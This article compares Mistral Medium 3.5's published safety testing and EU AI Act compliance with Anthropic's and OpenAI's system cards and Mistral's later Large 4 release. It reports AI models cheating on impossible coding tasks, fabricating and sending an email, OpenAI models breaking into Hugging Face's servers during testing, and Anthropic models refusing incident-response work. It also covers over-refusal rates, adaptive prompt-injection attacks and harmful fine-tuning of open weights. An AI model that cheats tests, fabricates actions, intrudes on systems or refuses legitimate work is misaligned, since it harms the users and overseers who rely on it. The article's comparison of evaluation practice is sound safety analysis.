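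Mistral has signed the EU's Code of Practice, which providers can use to show that they comply with the Act. The Future of Life Institute lists Mistral as a signatory, and the company ticked the corresponding box in the Ministral form. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the institute records no such limit for Mistral.

The code has three chapters. According to the European Commission, the transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter matters only for the most advanced models, those with systemic risk. The first two therefore apply to Medium 3.5. The third may also apply, depending on the compute figure, which Mistral hasn't published.

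Signatories with a model in the third chapter's scope commit to adopting a safety and security framework, which is close to what Mistral promised in Seoul. They base the decision to release a model on whether its systemic risks are acceptable, and they assign responsibility for those risks within the company. They also write a report on each model, which includes its system prompt, the principles it should follow and the topics it should refuse. They must notify the authorities of a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity.

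Mistral has published Medium 3.5's default system prompt but no list of topics the model should refuse. Even if the model were over the threshold, the lack of a public list wouldn't prove a breach, because safety reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. Mistral could have sent the office a full report without publishing any of it on Hugging Face.

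### The open-source exemption

The Act exempts open-source models from some documentation requirements. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu says the exemption from the documentation commitment covers models that are "free, open-source, and pose no systemic risk". Medium 3.5 has to meet all three conditions to qualify.

Mistral Medium 3.5 probably does not qualify for the open-source exemption, whatever its training compute. The exemption depends on the terms of the licence, and the licence's revenue limit already puts the model outside the usual definition of open source.

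Mistral posted a documentation file for Large 3, which has a fully permissive licence, but had posted none for Medium 3.5 by late May. This may just have been a delay, since the model was less than a month old. The AI Act also doesn't require providers to publish their technical documentation, since it is meant for regulators and for companies that build on the model.

### The training-data summary

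Providers must publish a summary of their training data, even for open-source models. The European Commission describes this as a duty on all providers of general-purpose models, who must follow a template from the AI Office.

Mistral was slow to comply for earlier models. A week after it released its 3-series in December 2025, Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that neither Mistral, OpenAI nor Google had published a meaningful summary for its latest models. The Ministral summary gives its last update as 31 July 2025, which can't be right because it also gives the model's release date as 2 December 2025. *Ministral 3 3B* (2026), an evaluation by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, dates the update to 31 July 2026, almost eight months after the model came out.

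In the summary, Mistral names Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, but describes the other public datasets only by type. Mistral says it trained the model on data from users who had not opted out and on synthetic text from models including Medium 3. It also mentions using filters and safety classifiers to remove illegal content from the training data, which is more than it has said about the data behind Medium 3.5. AIAL gave the summary a C, partly because Mistral didn't list the websites it had crawled.

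In late May, Mistral's legal page for Medium 3.5 had no link to a summary. Mistral may have added one since. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* keeps a running list of which models have a summary and which still need one. Mistral says on its help site that it doesn't disclose its training datasets, to protect its intellectual property. This needn't conflict with the Act, which requires a description of the data, not the data itself.

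Mistral might argue that it has until August 2027 to comply, the deadline for models released before 2 August 2025, because Medium 3.5 is legally the same model as Medium 3.0, which came out in May 2025. Mistral's legal site lists Medium 3.5 as a "Model Version" in the Medium 3.0 family. The argument would be weak, since Medium 3.5 replaced several separate models and has a newly trained image component.

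The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, two days after the Ministral update. It can demand information from providers, evaluate their models and order them to fix problems. It can also fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. AIAL evaluated the Ministral summary on 4 August and mentions no action by the Commission, though the powers had been in force for only two days. The Commission can now require Mistral to provide the training compute figure for Medium 3.5 to determine which rules apply to the model.

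## How other developers' cards compare

In its launch chart for Medium 3.5, which The Decoder reproduced, Mistral compared the model with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 and the Chinese models Kimi K2.5, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3.5. Sonnet 4.6 is also a good comparison for safety disclosure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for it runs to more than 130 pages and came out ten weeks before Medium 3.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) came out five days before Medium 3.5, so it shows what another developer was publishing at about the same time.

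Both of those models run only on servers their developers control or license. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers two models with open weights. The larger has about 117 billion parameters, close to Medium 3.5's 128 billion, but it uses only 5 billion of them per token.

| Question | Medium 3.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for chemical, biological and cyber misuse | None | Biology and cyber; the Opus 4.6 card covers chemistry | Yes | Yes, including on versions trained to be harmful |
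| Refusal and over-refusal rates | None | Both | Rates of safe answers | Rates of safe answers |
| Prompt injection in agent work | None | Coding, computer use and browsing | Connectors | Only attacks typed by the user |
| Deception or reward hacking | None | Both | Deception | No section on either |
| Outside testers | None named | Gray Swan, Andon Labs | SecureBio, Irregular, Apollo Research, US and UK government institutes | METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang reviewed the method |
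| Stated safety reason for release | None | No more capable than Opus 4.6, with the same safeguards | Testing under its safety framework, with its "strongest set of safeguards to date" | Below OpenAI's "High" risk level even after harmful training |

OpenAI and Anthropic are large, well-funded companies, and their cards are among the more detailed ones currently published. The table doesn't show what is normal among open-weight developers, in China or elsewhere.

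### What the published results look like

Anthropic's most useful numbers for anyone building an agent are its prompt injection results. Shade, a tool from the security firm Gray Swan, acts as the attacker and refines its injections when they fail. When Sonnet 4.6 operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended reasoning on and no added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 12.0% of the time. With 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded at least once for 42.9% of its goals.

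Anthropic's added safeguards cut the single-attempt rate to 8.0%, but the 200-attempt rate rose to 50.0%. All the 200-attempt figures in this test are multiples of one-fourteenth, so there were probably only 14 goals, which would make the increase a single goal. In coding environments, with the same reasoning setting, the attacker never succeeded.

Based on these numbers, a company would have good reason to require human approval for anything important that a desktop agent does after reading outside material. It would have somewhat less reason to worry about the same model editing code, a distinction it couldn't make for Medium 3.5.

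Anthropic also measured how much a prompt contributes to safety. With the ordinary tools of Claude Code, its coding product, Sonnet 4.6 refused 79.34% of malicious requests. The rate rose to 99.39% when Anthropic added instructions to the system prompt and a reminder to consider whether each file was malicious. Mistral published no such comparison for its own safety prompt.

On a broader set of requests, Sonnet 4.6 responded harmlessly to 99.38% of those that broke Anthropic's rules and refused 0.41% of harmless ones. Both figures are needed, since a model that refused everything would score perfectly on harmful requests.

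Anthropic published some unflattering results about Sonnet 4.6. When researchers gave the model coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, it cheated in 40% of cases, and in 28% when they told it not to. When asked to forward an email that was missing, it occasionally made one up and sent it.

GPT-5.5 did worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, when OpenAI tested it against known prompt injections arriving through connectors, the links to outside services that Le Chat's Work mode also uses. GPT-5.5 resisted 96.3% of the injections, down from 99.8%, so the failure rate rose from about 0.2% to 3.7%. OpenAI doesn't explain the drop, but the published figures let a customer considering an upgrade for better coding see that the newer model may need closer supervision when it has access to a mailbox.

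For gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested whether users could override a developer's instructions. The system message told the model not to say "access granted" unless a secret condition was met, and the user tried to make it say the phrase without meeting the condition. The model withheld the phrase in 78.0% of cases, compared with 91.7% for o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model. OpenAI warns that developers may therefore get less protection from system messages in gpt-oss than OpenAI gets from them in o4-mini. Mistral gives no comparable score for Medium 3.5.

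### Testing weights that anyone can change

OpenAI explains in the gpt-oss card that once weights are public, an attacker can train the model to stop refusing or to get better at causing harm, and OpenAI can't add safeguards or revoke access. Developers of hosted models also build versions without refusals for their own tests, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.6, but the public can't download those versions or train the originals without the developer's involvement.

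OpenAI trained harmful versions of gpt-oss-120b itself before an attacker could. It assumed a technically skilled attacker with strong training software, relevant data and a large computing budget. It rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests and trained separate versions to improve in biology and in hacking. The biology version practised web browsing and learned from data written by human experts. The hacking version practised on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system.

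OpenAI then ran its capability tests on the altered models, which it did not release. Its internal safety group concluded that neither reached the "High" level in OpenAI's safety framework. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), the team's paper on the method, reports that OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biological material out of the pre-training data and roughly halved the weight of several biology datasets. Limiting the training data in this way probably survives fine-tuning better than refusals do, because an attacker has to supply the missing knowledge.

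Outside experts reviewed the method before release, and OpenAI changed it in response to their criticism. METR (2025) concentrated on ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA, so this one test could decide whether a model counted as "High". After the review, OpenAI added training data on debugging lab protocols and a new test whose questions the model could not have seen. It adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations, and 11 of the 22 from all reviewers.

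OpenAI also asked whether releasing gpt-oss would give attackers anything they didn't already have. It ran biology tests on open Chinese models and found that, on most of the tests, at least one model scored at or near gpt-oss's level. OpenAI had not fine-tuned the Chinese models for harm, and they would presumably have scored higher if it had, which strengthens OpenAI's conclusion.

A weakness in this argument is that if every developer compares its release with the most capable open model so far, each increase in capability can be small while the total keeps growing. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through OpenAI's work, and adding them to the comparison made gpt-oss look less significant. The test of absolute capability is the better protection, but OpenAI set its own threshold, and future attackers will have better training methods than the ones its team used.

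Mistral's documents describe no test of this kind for Medium 3.5. gpt-oss accepts only text, which OpenAI says limits its use in laboratory work that depends on images. That reassurance wouldn't apply to Medium 3.5, which accepts images.

### How much testing Medium 3.5 warranted

A weaker model can reasonably get less testing, as Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 did. Anthropic doesn't consider it a frontier model. For severe risks, Anthropic ran only automated tests, without trials on human volunteers, and it didn't arrange an in-depth outside assessment of the model's alignment. It justified this by showing that Sonnet 4.6 was generally no more capable than Opus 4.6, which it had already tested more thoroughly and released under the same safeguards.

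To make the same argument, Mistral would need to cite a stronger model with published tests, and it cites none. Even Anthropic's lighter assessment included the prompt-injection, refusal and biology results that Medium 3.5 lacks.

Mistral's own marketing, which reports 77.6% on SWE-bench Verified, also makes it hard to call Medium 3.5 a weak model. Anthropic reports 79.6% for Sonnet 4.6 and 77.2% for Sonnet 4.5, and OpenAI reports 62.4% for gpt-oss-120b. Each company measured its own models on a benchmark with known faults, so a two-point gap means little, but a 15-point gap is harder to dismiss. OpenAI published far more safety testing nine months earlier for gpt-oss-120b, a clearly weaker coding model by this measure.

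Coding scores are weak evidence of a model's abilities in biology. Medium 3.5 may well be less dangerous there than gpt-oss, but it takes a biology test to find out. The risks of agent work depend more directly on the skills Mistral is advertising. If Medium 3.5 is good enough at those skills to compare with Sonnet, Mistral should test it for those risks the way Sonnet is tested, especially since Mistral can't withdraw the weights once they're released.

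An advantage of open weights is that outsiders can test the model without the developer's permission or cooperation. OpenAI, for example, ran biology tests on Chinese models. Anthropic included Kimi K2.5 in a comparison using an automated auditing tool called Petri, and found that Sonnet 4.6 had stronger safety properties. But outside testing usually starts after release, and someone has to choose the model and pay for the work. Neither company's comparison could have included Medium 3.5, which didn't exist yet.

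Like Mistral, Zhipu AI, which makes GLM, is an open-weight developer and Seoul signatory that had published no safety framework by December 2025. This makes Mistral's record less unusual, but it doesn't help anyone decide how to deploy Medium 3.5.

None of this ranks the models by safety. Mistral may have run tests that it didn't publish, and a developer that reports bad results can look worse than one that reports nothing. Scores from different cards can't be compared directly either, because they depend on the questions used. On OpenAI's older test, gpt-oss-120b gave no unsafe answers to requests for help with non-violent crime. On a newer set of harder, longer conversations, the same model scored 69.2% in the corresponding category.

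### Mistral Large 4

Mistral published more about safety when it released Large 4 in October. It wrote in the preview announcement that cybersecurity firms, vetted partners and state authorities were red-teaming the model, or attacking it to find weaknesses, before the weights came out. They used a version with less moderation and greater cyber capabilities, which is a sensible way to prepare for open weights because attackers can remove moderation too. Mistral then trained the model for three more weeks, so some findings about the preview may not apply to the downloadable version.

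Mistral reported a safety score for Large 4 when it released the weights. The model refused an average of 96.6% of malicious cyber requests from three test sets (JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm). On the same prompts, Kimi K3 refused 94%, GLM-5.3 87%, Google's Gemma-4-31B 84% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 51%. Mistral names the tests and the competing models, so others can check the result.

The 96.6% score covers only cyber requests, and at least one of the test sets may be too easy. Before launching GPT-5.4, OpenAI replaced its own StrongREJECT-based test with a harder one in which the attacker adapts over a whole conversation. The score also describes the model before anyone has fine-tuned it, so it can't be used to answer the question OpenAI asked about gpt-oss.

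That question matters more for Large 4 because Mistral reports high scores for it on cybersecurity tests. According to the preview announcement, the model solved 93% of Cybench, a set of 40 exercises from security competitions. Mistral also reports that it scored 82% on a test of reproducing a real software vulnerability and then patching it, the highest of any model. Mistral says Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored near zero on that test because they refused to do it.

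Mistral considers such refusals a failing of closed models, because defenders often have to prove that a flaw is real before they can fix it. Some evidence supports this view. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reports that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers during testing in July. Hugging Face's staff asked Anthropic's models to help with the response, but the models refused much of the work, and the team switched to an open Chinese model.

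Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Nolan that once weights are public "it's impossible to cut off access". This is a good reason for a bank to choose Large 4 if it worries about losing a supplier during an attack. OpenAI described the same feature as a risk in the gpt-oss card, because nobody can cut off an attacker's access either.

Stock also called Large 4 the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, but in Mistral's own chart of an independent cyber index it scores 51%, behind the Chinese models MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 56% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 57%. The lower ranking helps Mistral's case for releasing the weights, because Large 4 adds less to what attackers can do if they can already download models that are about as good.

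Unlike the Medium 3.5 documents, Mistral's launch posts for Large 4 give a measured refusal rate and describe outside testing done before Mistral released the weights. This may be a new policy, or Mistral may have made an exception for a model it was marketing for its hacking skills. Mistral could run the three test sets on Medium 3.5 too.
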